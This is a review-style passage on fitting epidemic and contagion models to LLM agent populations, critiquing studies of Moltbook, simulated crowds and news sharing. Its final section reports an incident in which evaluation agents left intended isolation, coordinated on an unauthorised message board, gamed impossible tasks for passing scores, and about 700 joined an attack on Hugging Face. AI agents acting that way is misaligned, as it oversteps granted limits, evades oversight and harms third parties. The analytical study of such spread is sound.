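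However, the shape of the curve depends heavily on the agent's instructions. The default persona described an agent that tends to accept a claim once enough trusted peers do, which is already a threshold rule. Qwen never adopted any claim when given a highly sceptical persona, but needed only one adopting peer when given a credulous one. A few sentences in the prompt can therefore change whether the same model shows no contagion, something close to simple contagion, or complex contagion.

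Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, varied the number of contacts that had shared a post and the total number of contacts. They used the model mistral:7b and four short political posts, two about migration, one about police funding and one about gun rights. They prompted the model to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. They tested each combination 200 times, with up to 155 contacts, which took about two million queries per post.

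Agents with more contacts needed a larger number of them, but a smaller fraction, to share a post before they were likely to share it themselves. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share when about six or seven of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18.

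The choice of post made the most difference for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun-rights post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for each of the other three posts. A single exposure can therefore usually be enough for a model to share one post, even if the same model needs repeated exposure to share another.

### From single answers to cascades

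Baumann and Starnini simulated 1,000 agents on three kinds of network, with the language model making every decision. An agent that declined to share a post got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared it, and sharing was permanent. The researchers started 100 cascades from each of up to 12 seed sizes (the fraction of agents sharing the post at the start) and defined the tipping seed as the seed size from which the post reached half the agents.

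On a network with a few large hubs, the tipping seed ranged from 6% to 15% of agents, depending on the post. On a random network where agents had five contacts on average, it ranged from 6% to 21%. Reducing the average to two contacts lowered the seed needed for the gun-rights post from 6% to about 3%, but made the other posts harder to spread. When one sharing contact is often enough to persuade an agent, agents with fewer contacts are easier to persuade because each contact is a larger fraction of their total.

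The researchers then replaced the model with random draws from the measured probabilities. The cascades closely matched those of the full simulation, although two posts spread slightly earlier with the real model. This is a good check of the calculation, but agreement was likely because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. Predictions were much worse when the researchers ignored the number of contacts and used the average response to each fraction. On the network with hubs, these predictions missed the final share of sharers by 17 to 38 percentage points on average.

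That finding casts doubt on one step in the population simulations by Banerjee and Moghaddas. They placed 30 agents on a network, converted each agent's fraction of believing neighbours into a number out of ten, and used the model's chance of adoption at that number. An agent with one believing neighbour out of six would respond as if about two of its ten peers believed the claim. The model ran live, but it always returns the same probability for the same prompt, so a table of the measured values would have given the same result. The agents never exchanged messages. The language model supplied the adoption and retention probabilities, and the researchers' program handled the network, the seeds and the random draws.

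### Lock-in

Banerjee and Moghaddas also measured how readily agents keep a belief, to find out whether it would last without support. They told the model that it currently believed the claim and how many peers still did, then asked whether to maintain or abandon the belief. In the simulation, undecided agents adopted the claim according to the first measurement, and believers dropped it according to the second.

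The program then varied the share of the 30 agents that were permanent believers, or "zealots", raising it in steps from zero to 40% and then lowering it back to zero. With Qwen, the population reached full adoption as the share rose and stayed there as it fell, even after no zealots remained. The area of the loop between the two paths, used to summarise each test, was 0.067 for the plausible claim, 0.096 for the borderline one and 0.252 for the implausible one.

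These areas measure how hard a belief is to establish more than how firmly agents hold it afterwards. The downward path stayed at full adoption for all three claims, so the areas differ only because of the upward path. If the population had switched all at once, the areas would correspond to switches at about 7%, 10% and 30% zealots. With Mistral, the loop for the plausible claim had zero area because agents adopted the claim so readily that zealots made no difference, but the belief was just as persistent.

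The implausible claim needed a large share of zealots to take hold but then persisted without any. This is evidence for complex contagion because the βI² model predicts two stable outcomes under the same conditions. Persistence alone would not be enough, since an SIS infection with R0 above 1 also outlasts its seeds.

Removing support is also a mild test, because no simulated agent argued against the belief and none saw the actual weather the next day. The adoption prompt also described the remaining peers as undecided, while the retention prompt described them as having dropped the belief. The result therefore shows that agreement among peers can sustain a belief without zealots, but not that the belief would survive a correction.

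### Lower thresholds than people

Complex contagion needs a smaller critical mass if agents are easier to persuade than people. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people in choice experiments. Human participants had repeatedly chosen one of three energy policies or one of three messaging apps, or rejected all three. Each option's description included the percentage of the participant's friends who already supported the policy or used the app. The researchers gave the same kind of task to five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and told them to answer as a person with a given participant's age, education, income and other characteristics. There were 277 matched participants for the policies and 284 for the apps.

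These choices give an estimate of each participant's threshold, the fraction of friends who must adopt something before the participant does. In both experiments, all five models had lower average thresholds than people did. In the policy experiment, friends' support accounted for 13% of the weight in people's choices, 24% to 51% in the choices of four models, and 12% in GPT-5 mini's.

The average threshold is a poor guide to how far a behaviour will spread. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) compares two groups of ten agents, in which each agent adopts a behaviour once a certain number of others have. The average threshold is 4.5 in both groups. In the first, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, ..., 9, and each adoption triggers the next until all ten agents have adopted. In the second, five agents have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, so the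 spread stops at five.

People's thresholds in the choice experiments resembled those of the second group, with many close to either zero or one, while most models' thresholds clustered near zero. An agent with eight friends and a threshold of 10% adopts as soon as one friend does. With thresholds this low, a behaviour that needs reinforcement among people spreads almost like a simple contagion among agents. However, a threshold of zero may also mean that the agent chose the policy or app without support from friends, which is not social influence.

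Feng and colleagues then simulated spread on 18 school friendship networks of 25 to 1,877 people, assigning the estimated thresholds to the members without running any language model. When 1% of members, chosen at random, started as adopters, replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied the average number of policy supporters by 1.14 and of app users by 2.22. All five models increased adoption, but these two figures are for the oldest model in the study.

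### How many committed agents overturn a convention

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measures critical mass in a different process, competition between two conventions. Pairs of agents repeatedly try to pick the same one of two words, and each agent remembers its last five interactions. The agents follow decision rules that earlier work had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, so the researchers could simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents without querying the models again.

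The tests of critical mass started with 10,000 agents that shared an established convention, except for some committed agents that always used the other word. The critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. On the network with the most uneven distribution of links, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were the best-connected ones, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were the least connected. This order held in every condition, with some ties.

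The committed agents needed about the same share of interactions in all three cases. In these simulations, an agent's share of interactions was proportional to its number of links. By the paper's degree figures, the top 2.6% of agents by number of links (the unrounded median) had about 16% of all link ends, and so did the bottom 35%. A random 16% of agents also has 16% of the link ends on average. Hubs were therefore effective because each one took part in more interactions.

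With random placement, the results varied by model. The table gives median critical masses over 11 word pairs, both on a sparse network with four links per agent and in a fully connected population. The stronger convention is the one the fully connected population tends to choose on its own.

| Model | Overturning the stronger convention: sparse / fully connected | Overturning the weaker convention: sparse / fully connected |
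|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% / 16.6% | 5.1% / 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% / 28.8% | 10.2% / 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% / 43.5% | 7.0% / 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% / 23.7% | 0.3% / 0.2% |

Tests in a well-mixed population would overstate the robustness of a sparse network for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and understate it for Llama's stronger convention. The medians also leave out 15 cases, all with Llama, in which the convention collapsed without any committed agents. In seven other cases, the convention gave way only when every agent was committed. A critical mass therefore applies only to a particular model, convention and network, not to AI agents in general.

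### When clustering helps

In a clustered network, an agent's contacts are also in contact with one another. This wastes exposures in a simple contagion, because carriers keep contacting the same agents, but in a complex contagion those repeated contacts provide the reinforcement that adoption requires.

A small example from Wan and colleagues shows the trade-off. Three neighbouring agents carry a behaviour, and every agent has six links. If the agents form a ring and each has links to the nearest three on either side, the carriers reach six other agents: two have contact with all three carriers, two with two carriers and two with one. In a random network the carriers typically reach 14 agents, each with one exposure. Suppose the first two sources succeed with probability p₁ and the third with probability p₂. The expected numbers of new adopters in the first round are:

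| p₁ | p₂ | Ring | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 (simple contagion) | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

Even when a third source is four times as persuasive as the first, the ring barely outperforms the random network. It has a clear advantage only when one or two sources are almost never enough to persuade an agent. Wan and colleagues found the same in full simulations. Under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks outperformed random ones by at least 5% in only 22% of the combinations of p₁ and p₂ they examined. The advantage shrank further when carriers stayed influential for longer, had more neighbours or needed more sources before reinforcement began.

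Banerjee and Moghaddas tested clustering with the measured adoption curves. These lie in the favourable region because adoption was near zero without endorsements and near certain with many. They ran 100 simulations on each of two networks, a clustered ring and a random network, with 30 agents and an average of six links per agent. For Qwen, a borderline temperature claim reached 67% of agents on the ring and 43% on the random network. The figures were 83% and 65% for Mistral, and 62% and 48% for Qwen with claims about commuting times. The researchers chose claims near the tipping point, where the network matters most, because a very plausible claim would spread through both networks and a very implausible one through neither.

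Where clustering does matter, simple and complex contagion call for opposite designs.

| Design choice | If one source is enough | If several sources are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Links between distant teams | carry the behaviour to new teams | often fail, because each delivers only one exposure |
| Overlapping contacts within a team | waste exposures | provide reinforcement |
| More contacts per agent | raise R0 if each link carries the same exposure | can block a lone carrier if agents need a certain fraction of their contacts |
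| Seeds placed close together | compete for the same agents | can start an outbreak that scattered seeds would not |

An operator would contain a simple contagion by dividing agents into close-knit teams with few links between them, but those teams could help a complex contagion take hold. To spread a useful habit that needs reinforcement, the operator should introduce it to several members of one team instead of one member of each team. An operator who does not know which kind of contagion to expect should probably plan for the simple kind, because random links spread behaviours at least as far as clustered ones in most of the cases that Wan and colleagues examined. Agents that store content in files also stay influential for a long time, which weakens the advantage of clustering.

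### Telling the two apart

An experiment can distinguish simple from complex contagion by varying the number of independent sources while keeping the number of messages constant. The table assumes that a first source succeeds 20% of the time. In the complex case, each message from a second or later source succeeds 50% of the time.

| Exposure | Simple contagion | Complex contagion |
|---|---|---|
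| One message from one sender | 20% | 20% |
| Three messages from one sender | 49% | 49% |
| One message from each of three senders | 49% | 80% |

The most important comparison is between the last two rows, because a rise from the first row to the second shows only that repetition helps. The formula behind the 49% assumes that each message is an independent attempt, but a language model may discount a message it has already read or become suspicious of it. Measuring the second row directly avoids this assumption. About 50 trials per condition would be enough to distinguish 49% from 80%, but distinguishing 49% from 60% would take more than 300.

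The senders should use the same arguments and be described as having the same expertise, so that a third sender adds only another source. The experimenter should vary the recipient's total number of contacts separately, because Baumann and Starnini found that this number changes the response. Their prompts, like those of Banerjee and Moghaddas, stated how many peers had adopted something. Delivering actual messages would show whether agents keep track of their sources without being given a count, and whether several accounts run by one operator have the same effect as several independent agents.

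A model's prediction of the outcome can't replace this experiment. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with simulations for 30 experiments based on classic human studies. The best model had a net score of 0.847 for predicting the direction of an effect, but only 0.453 when the effect had to emerge from the actions of simulated participants.

Experiments so far give mixed evidence on whether repeated exposure matters. Content spread along the chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues even though each newcomer met only one carrier, and alarm in the simulated crowd did not need a critical mass to spread. But agreement among posters swayed the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Content that can spread from one source may still spread more easily from several. A test with a single carrier can therefore show that reinforcement isn't strictly necessary,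 but it cannot measure how much reinforcement would add.

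## Fitting epidemic models to observed agent populations

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the seeds and knew which agents had met a carrier. On a public platform or after an accident, they often know only which agents adopted a behaviour and when, and have to infer the rates from that.

### Estimating the rates

The most direct method is to count events. Suppose that over the observation period, agents spend a total of 200 agent-hours infected, 20 of them recover, 30 other agents become infected, and on average 75% of the population is susceptible. Then γ = 20/200 = 0.1 per hour, β = 30/(200 × 0.75) = 0.2 per hour, and R0 = β/γ = 2.

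Counting requires a record of each agent's state over time. Researchers who know only the total number of carriers over time can instead vary β and γ until the model's curve fits the data as closely as possible. They usually report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical gap between the curve and the data.

The early part of an SIS curve is not enough to estimate both β and γ, because initial growth depends only on the difference between them. An infection with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 per round initially grows at a rate of 0.5, and so does one with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1. The two curves separate only later, as the first levels off at 50% of agents and the second at 83%. The plateau alone is not enough either, because it depends only on the ratio of the rates.

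The formulas from earlier sections also give R0 from a single observed quantity, if their assumptions hold.

| Observed quantity | Estimate of R0 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Steady infected share I in an SIS model | 1/(1 − I) | the infection has reached its endemic level |
| Share z ever infected in an SIR model | −ln(1 − z)/z | the outbreak is over and began with few seeds |
| Early growth rate r | 1 + rT, or exp(rT) | the generation interval T is known |

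The first two formulas cannot give a value below 1, because they assume that the infection has persisted or caused a large outbreak. They can estimate how far above the threshold an epidemic was, but not whether it was above the threshold.

### The same curve without contagion

All these methods assume that new infections come from existing carriers. A good fit does not test this assumption, because agents that never communicate can produce the same curve. In the SI model, the infected share follows 1/[1 + exp(−β(t − t₀))], where t₀ is the time when half the agents are infected. The share follows the same formula if each agent adopts the behaviour independently, at times drawn from a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with mean t₀ and a standard deviation of about 1.8/β.

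Suppose the owners of 1,000 isolated agents install a software update on their own schedules, and the installation dates follow a logistic distribution with a mean of day 5 and a standard deviation of 1.8 days. The share of agents with the update would then match an SI outbreak with β = 1 per day. Fitting the SI model would give an excellent fit and a transmission rate, although no agent had influenced another.

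Many common causes can lead agents to adopt the same behaviour without contagion, including shared models and tasks, prompts copied from the same guides, news stories, and owners who run hundreds of agents. To separate contagion from these causes, researchers need to show that an agent becomes more likely to adopt the behaviour after its own contact with a carrier. They should compare it with agents that have the same model and instructions but had no such contact at that time.

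### Capability mentions on Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the SIS model to 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents, about half of everything posted on Moltbook in its first 12 days. They searched for keywords that referred to 47 capabilities, of which they classed 29 as benign (such as GitHub and Python), 11 as dual-use (such as trading and automation) and 7 as risky (such as software exploits). At least one keyword appeared in the posts of 18,350 agents. Although the model treats whole communities as infected or susceptible, the estimate of R0 counts agents:

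R0 = 1/(1 − f)

Here f is the share of the 18,350 agents that had mentioned a capability in the category by the end of the 12 days.

This is the SIS formula from the table, with f in place of the endemic level. But f includes every agent that has ever mentioned a capability in the category, so it keeps rising as the observation period gets longer. Suppose agents ignore one another, and each has a 10% chance per day of mentioning a dual-use capability. After 12 days, 72% have done so, and the formula gives an R0 of 3.5. After 24 days it gives 12.5, although nothing about the agents has changed.

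The table compares the published values with two alternatives. The shares for benign and risky capabilities, the final-size estimates and the middle value in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Category | f | Reported R0 | SIR final-size formula | Same formula as reported, all 46,872 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 71.7% | 3.53 | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| Benign | 57% | 2.33 | 1.48 | 1.29 |
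| Risky | 21% | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

The final-size formula suits a cumulative share better, but it assumes that agents become immune and that the outbreak is over. Neither assumption fits an SIS model of a 12-day-old platform. The formula also gives an R₀ above 1 for any f above zero, so using it would not show whether the mentions were spreading.

Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that any adoption at all produces an R0 above 1, and argue that the differences between categories are what matters. But those differences only restate the differences in f. An agent counts towards the dual-use category if it mentions trading or automation, which are everyday topics, so a high f may reflect a broad list of keywords. As a robustness check, they split the 12 days in half and found R0 above 1 in both halves for every category, but the formula gives that result whenever there is any adoption.

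The study also reports an R0 of 1.09 for prompt injection (text that manipulates an agent into ignoring its instructions) and presents this as evidence that communities take up the topic faster than others drop it. But the figure comes from the number of agents that mentioned the topic, 1,586 of the 18,350 (8.6%), and does not measure how quickly any community dropped it.

### The claim that spread resists suppression

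Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the spread would survive even large cuts in transmission. They state the standard rule that reducing β by a fraction X multiplies R0 by 1 − X, but their reported results instead match a calculation that reduces f first and then recalculates R0 as 1/(1 − f).

| Scenario | Risky | Benign | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.26 | 2.33 | 3.53 |
| 30% cut, by the stated rule | 0.88 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
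| 30% cut, by reducing f to 70% of its value | 1.17 | 1.67 | 2.01 |
| 30% cut, as reported | – | – | 2.01 |
| 70% cut, by the stated rule | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| 70% cut with faster recovery, by reducing f to 15% of its value | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| 70% cut with faster recovery, as reported | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.12 |

A 70% cut in transmission combined with a doubled recovery rate would produce the factor of 15%. Under the stated rule, that combination would lower R0 to between 0.19 and 0.53, below the threshold in every category. When f is reduced instead, R0 approaches 1 but cannot fall below it, even if the intervention prevents 99% of mentions. The apparent resistance to suppression therefore comes from the formula.

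The corrected figures do not show that a 30% cut would stop agents from mentioning risky capabilities, because the starting value of 1.26 is not a sound estimate either. If agents mention these capabilities mainly because of their owners' instructions, reducing contact between agents would have little effect.

### Doubling times and the timing test

Zerhoudi and colleagues checked the first method by fitting exponential growth curves to the mentions, and found doubling times of 11.5 to 13 hours. They report that the two methods agree for generation intervals of 5 to 39 hours, a range they consider realistic.

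This agreement is weak support because the intervals were not measured and are simply the values that make the methods agree. All three categories grew at nearly the same speed, so their very different R0 values require very different intervals. With a doubling time of 12 hours, the formula 1 + rT gives 1.26 if T is 4.5 hours and 3.53 if T is 44 hours. There is no obvious reason why a mention of trading should take almost ten times as long to prompt another as a mention of an exploit does on the same platform. If the interval were 12 hours for every category, all three R0 values would be between 1.6 and 1.7.

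The platform was also growing very fast. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed Moltbook for eight months and describes its first few weeks as a launch burst. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 and then fell by more than a factor of ten. In such a burst, the number of agents mentioning almost any common topic grows quickly even if each agent's chance of mentioning it stays constant. Dividing mentions by the number of active agents would remove much of this effect.

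The study's timing test is more informative. It compared the real timing of mentions with 1,000 random shuffles that kept fixed which agent had posted in which community. Mentions of dual-use capabilities were clustered in a way that chance would very rarely produce (p < 0.001), and the result for benign capabilities was also significant (p = 0.005). The test found no significant clustering for risky capabilities (p = 0.993). If the test was one-sided, as the other results suggest, about 99% of the shuffled versions for these capabilities were at least as clustered as the real data.

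The test therefore provides no evidence that mentions of risky capabilities spread between agents, although the study reports an R0 above 1 for them and describes their spread as endemic. For the other two categories, the test rules out mentions being timed independently of one another, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. If a company releases a trading tool and hundreds of owners tell their agents about it that evening, the mentions will cluster even if no agent influences another. Zerhoudi and colleagues say they cannot fully separate spread from the effect of similar prompts without an intervention.

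### Alarm in a simulated crowd

The crowd simulation in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* has the advantage that the researcher controlled which agents were alarmed at the start. In the evacuation scenario, 24 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to leave a building, and one began in a panic. About every 3.5 seconds, each agent received a description of what it could see, hear and feel, and the model updated that agent's mood and outward behaviour. The program had no rule for passing emotions between agents.

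In the simulations used to fit the epidemic models, the agents gathered in a safe area after leaving the building, and the simulation continued for 180 seconds. Averaged over 20 runs, the share of agents who were alarmed rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell as agents reached safety and settled at about 22%.

| Model | RMSE | Result of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | 0.076 | follows the persistent plateau |
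| SIR | 0.128 | fits poorly, with a recovery rate of only 0.02 and R0 = 5.0 |
| SIS with a critical mass | 0.076 | reduces to ordinary SIS |

The third model replaced the infection term βI(1 − I) with βI^h(1 − I), where an exponent h above 1 would indicate complex contagion. The best-fitting h was close to 1. A single alarmed agent was usually enough to start an outbreak, so any critical mass was probably no larger than about 5% of the crowd.

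With constant rates, neither SIS nor SIR can reproduce the observed rise to 47% and fall to a plateau of 22%. An SIS infection that starts below its endemic level rises towards it and never overshoots, so reaching 47% would require an R0 of at least 1.9, but a plateau of 22% implies an R0 of about 1.3. An SIR infection can peak and fall, but it then disappears. The fitted SIR model avoided this only because its recovery rate was so low that many agents were still alarmed when the simulation ended, and the study calls the resulting R0 uninterpretable.

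The rates probably changed because the agents' surroundings changed. While the agents were fleeing, the situation alarmed them, and each alarmed neighbour added to their alarm. In the assembly area, they had good reason to calm down whatever their neighbours were doing. A model with one pair of rates before arrival and another afterwards would be more realistic, but the extra parameters would also make it easier to fit, so it should be tested on runs not used for fitting.

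The runs also differed widely. The late level of alarm ranged from zero to 76%, so the average plateau of 22% describes few individual crowds. Fitting the SIS model to each run separately gave very uncertain estimates of β and γ. Their ratio, R0, was more stable, with a median of 1.4 and values above 1 in 19 of the 20 runs.

The evacuation also shows how hard it is to separate contagion from a common cause. In 20 shorter runs, agents with alarmed neighbours became more alarmed at the next step. This link disappeared once the analysis controlled for differences between runs and the general rise in alarm during each run. The agents may have become alarmed together because they were all in the same emergency.

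A different scenario provides better evidence of contagion. The researcher placed 26 agents in a long lane, told them nothing about an emergency and made four at one end panic. Among the agents that became alarmed, those farther away tended to become alarmed later, by about one second per metre. Of the agents within 12 metres of the source, 97% became alarmed, compared with 15% in the most distant part of the lane. A cause that affected the whole crowd at once would not produce this pattern.

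### News of armed conflict

Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, fitted an SI model to news sharing among 128 copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. Each agent had five network links and one of 32 personality profiles. They gave one agent a report of a peaceful protest or a violent attack in the Philippines, then asked the agents that received it whether they wanted to share it. They ran five 15-round simulations for each of ten reports. An agent that shared the news counted as engaged from then on. Because this design ruled out recovery, the SI model's good fit is not evidence that agents never lose interest.

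In separate tests, the profiles fell into two groups. Agents in one group agreed to share a report 82% of the time, and those in the other only 5% of the time. Tian and colleagues therefore used one transmission rate for each group:

dU₁/dt = −kτ₁U₁E

dU₂/dt = −kτ₂U₂E

U₁ and U₂ are the shares of the population that belong to each group and have not yet engaged, E is the engaged share, and k = 5 is the number of links. The best-fitting rates per link were τ₁ = 0.013 and τ₂ = 0.285. With only these two parameters, the model followed the average curve closely (RMSE = 0.022).

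Over the 15 rounds, engagement flattened out at between 80% and 90% because the eager group had mostly finished sharing and the reluctant group was joining slowly. Even when all five neighbours of a reluctant agent have engaged, the fitted rate implies a wait of about 16 rounds, which is longer than the simulation. An SIS model with an R0 between 5 and 10 has the same plateau, so an observer who had only this curve might mistake differences between agents for recovery.

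Tian and colleagues also compared fitting the curve with fitting individual decisions. A model with 33 parameters, estimated from each agent's answers, reproduced the average curve less well than the two-parameter model (RMSE 0.041). With only two personality groups, the decision-based model did much worse (0.139). They explain that the two-parameter model had an advantage because they chose its rates to match the curve.

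The fitted rates can match the curve closely without describing how agents decide. The fitted rate for the eager group is 0.285 per link, although these agents agreed to share 82% of the time when asked. One likely reason is that the equations assume engaged agents are scattered at random. In the real network they are clustered around the seed, so many of their links lead to agents that have already engaged, which lowers the fitted rate. Using 0.285 as a transmission probability on a different network would probably give the wrong speed of spread.

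### Repeated phrases on Moltbook

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) looks for spread between agents in an archive of Moltbook's first three weeks, when 90,704 agents were active. It defines a cascade as a set of posts by at least two agents that share a sequence of two to five words, and treats the earliest post as the source. This produced 10,323 cascades with about 8.6 million adoptions in total.

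Two agents can easily use the same two words in a row without having read each other's posts, especially if they run on the same model. The archive does not record which model an agent uses, so the researchers could not check for this, which they list as a limitation. The archive contains only about 2.7 million interactions, so each one would have to count as an adoption in about three cascades on average. That suggests the method counts a lot of ordinary shared vocabulary as adoption.

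Cascade sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so most cascades were small and a few were very large. This is not strong evidence of contagion, because the frequencies of words and phrases in ordinary text also vary enormously.

Yee and Koh also examined how exposure affects adoption. Their fitted formula puts the chance of adoption at 0.8% with no exposures, 3% after five, 9% after ten and a maximum of 22% after about 22. They concluded that the effect saturates, with each further exposure adding less, but the second five exposures add more than twice as much as the first five. The curve therefore accelerates at first, as in complex contagion, and flattens only later. Even diminishing returns would not rule out simple contagion, since independent exposures also produce them.

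In a second analysis, of a random sample of 100 cascades, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, which appears to contradict the first analysis. Selection is a more likely explanation than an effect of exposure, which would mean that five exposures reduce an agent's rate of adoption by 96%. The agents most inclined to use a phrase adopt it early and leave the comparison, so those that remain after many exposures are mostly agents that were never likely to use it. A researcher who fits a model that treats all agents as equally susceptible would mistake this selection for an effect of exposure.

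### Negative posts and their replies

Replies at least show which agent responded to which post. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used a program to label 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts attracted 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. Of the replies to negative posts and comments, 30% were negative, 53% neutral and 17% positive.

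When the researchers randomly shuffled the reply labels, only 20% of replies to negative content were negative, so a negative post or comment was associated with about ten extra negative replies per hundred. Some of these may reflect the subject rather than the mood, since a reply about a security failure is likely to contain negative words whatever the tone of the original post.

They also tested whether negativity carried over from one day to the next. Post sentiment had a correlation of 0.55 with comment sentiment on the same day and 0.54 with comment sentiment on the next day. If posts had a delayed influence, the second figure should have been clearly higher. The similar values are more consistent with agents reacting to the current conversation, although daily averages could hide delays of a few hours.

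These figures can't give a reliable reproduction number because the archive is missing many comments. It has 1.5 million for 14 weeks, while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 3.9 million from the first 12 days alone. Negative posts in the archive received 1.54 comments on average, and 30% of 1.54 is about 0.46 negative replies per negative post, well below the threshold of 1. The true number of replies could be several times higher, enough to bring the estimate above 1. Missing comments affect the 30% much less, provided they resemble the ones in the archive.

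Moltbook's discussion threads also differ in shape from those a simple epidemic model would produce. De Marzo and colleagues compared them with a branching process exactly at the threshold, in which a thread's depth and width should both grow with the square root of its size. In the real threads, width grew almost in proportion to size, while depth hardly grew and had a median of three levels. Most replies went to the original post, so a large thread is better evidence of one widely read post than of a long chain of transmission.

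They also found that posts receive new comments at a rate roughly inversely proportional to their age. A constant transmission rate β therefore overstates the influence of old posts and understates that of new ones.

### Human influence on Moltbook

One human owner can cause many agents to adopt the same behaviour, but the platform's data do not show this influence directly. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind some 1.5 million registered agents, or an average of 88 agents per person. A thousand agents adopting a phrase on the same day may therefore result from only a dozen human decisions.

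Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that posts only when its scheduler runs it should post at regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's posting intervals by their mean, then classed agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were classed as autonomous, 55% as human-influenced, and 30% fell in between.

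These percentages are uncertain because nobody knows which agents were acting alone. An agent acting alone can also have irregular timing if it wakes regularly but posts only when something interests it. The platform was also offline for part of the period. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the dates and times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. If the calculation included the shutdown, an agent with 20 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would have a ratio above 1.4 and count as human-influenced.

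Li uses the shutdown to validate the method. Every agent needed a new login afterwards, and 88% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which is consistent with people actively managing them. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose to 48% over the next few days, and attributes this to scheduled agents returning without manual help. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the need for a new login.

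The analysis of individual themes is more useful for judging contagion. Li traced each of six themes that had attracted public attention, including claims of consciousness and an invented religion, to the first agent that posted about it. None of these agents had clearly regular timing. On average, 91% of the posts and comments on these themes were top-level posts. Li interprets this as people broadcasting the themes, but an agent that picks up an idea from its feed could also write a new post about it.

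One theme, the phrase "my human", has an identifiable common cause. It appeared in 17% of posts before the shutdown, and the platform's instructions to agents contained similar wording. An SIS model fitted to this phrase could give a plausible R0 even if every agent had copied it from the instruction file rather than from other agents.

A few operators can also dominate the data. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected, almost all on one day, and often commented on the same post within seconds of one another. Li collected only about 12% of the platform's comments, so the four accounts' share of the total was probably much smaller. But an analysis that treated each comment in the sample as a separate contact would mostly measure how those accounts behaved.

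### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of collective behaviour among agents is the intrusion into Hugging Face, which Wu and colleagues suggest may have involved contagion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and had access to OpenAI's records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a security evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them came to use an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these board users joined the attack.

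The counts show that many agents found the board and that participation in the attack was common among its users, but they do not give a transmission probability. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, but the 1,200 includes agents that may have stopped before the attack began. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. The participants were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. For this one incident, the formula 1/(1 − f) would give an R0 of 2.4 using the first share, at least 10 using the second and barely more than 1 using the third.

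The number of participants is also a poor guide to the speed of spread. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, which enlarged the population at risk. Many runs ended on 12 July, and activity related to the attack fell sharply. A model that ignored these changes would attribute growth from the new launches to faster transmission and count the ended runs as recoveries.

Many of the agents that found the board also had a common cause for their behaviour, because they had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for other ways to get a passing score. But the timeline suggests that communication played an important part. Hundreds of agents switched from other projects to the attack after one agent had shared a method on the board and another had confirmed that it worked. Independent discovery is unlikely to explain why so many switched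 at that point.

A message on a shared board spreads differently from one passed between pairs of agents. In a pairwise model, new infections appear at the rate βSI, so removing half the carriers halves the rate. On a board, every agent that visits can read the message, so new infections appear at a rate closer to aS, where a is the rate at which agents read the message and act on it. Removing half the carriers then makes little immediate difference, but deleting the message could stop most of the spread. The message can also keep infecting readers after its author's run has ended.

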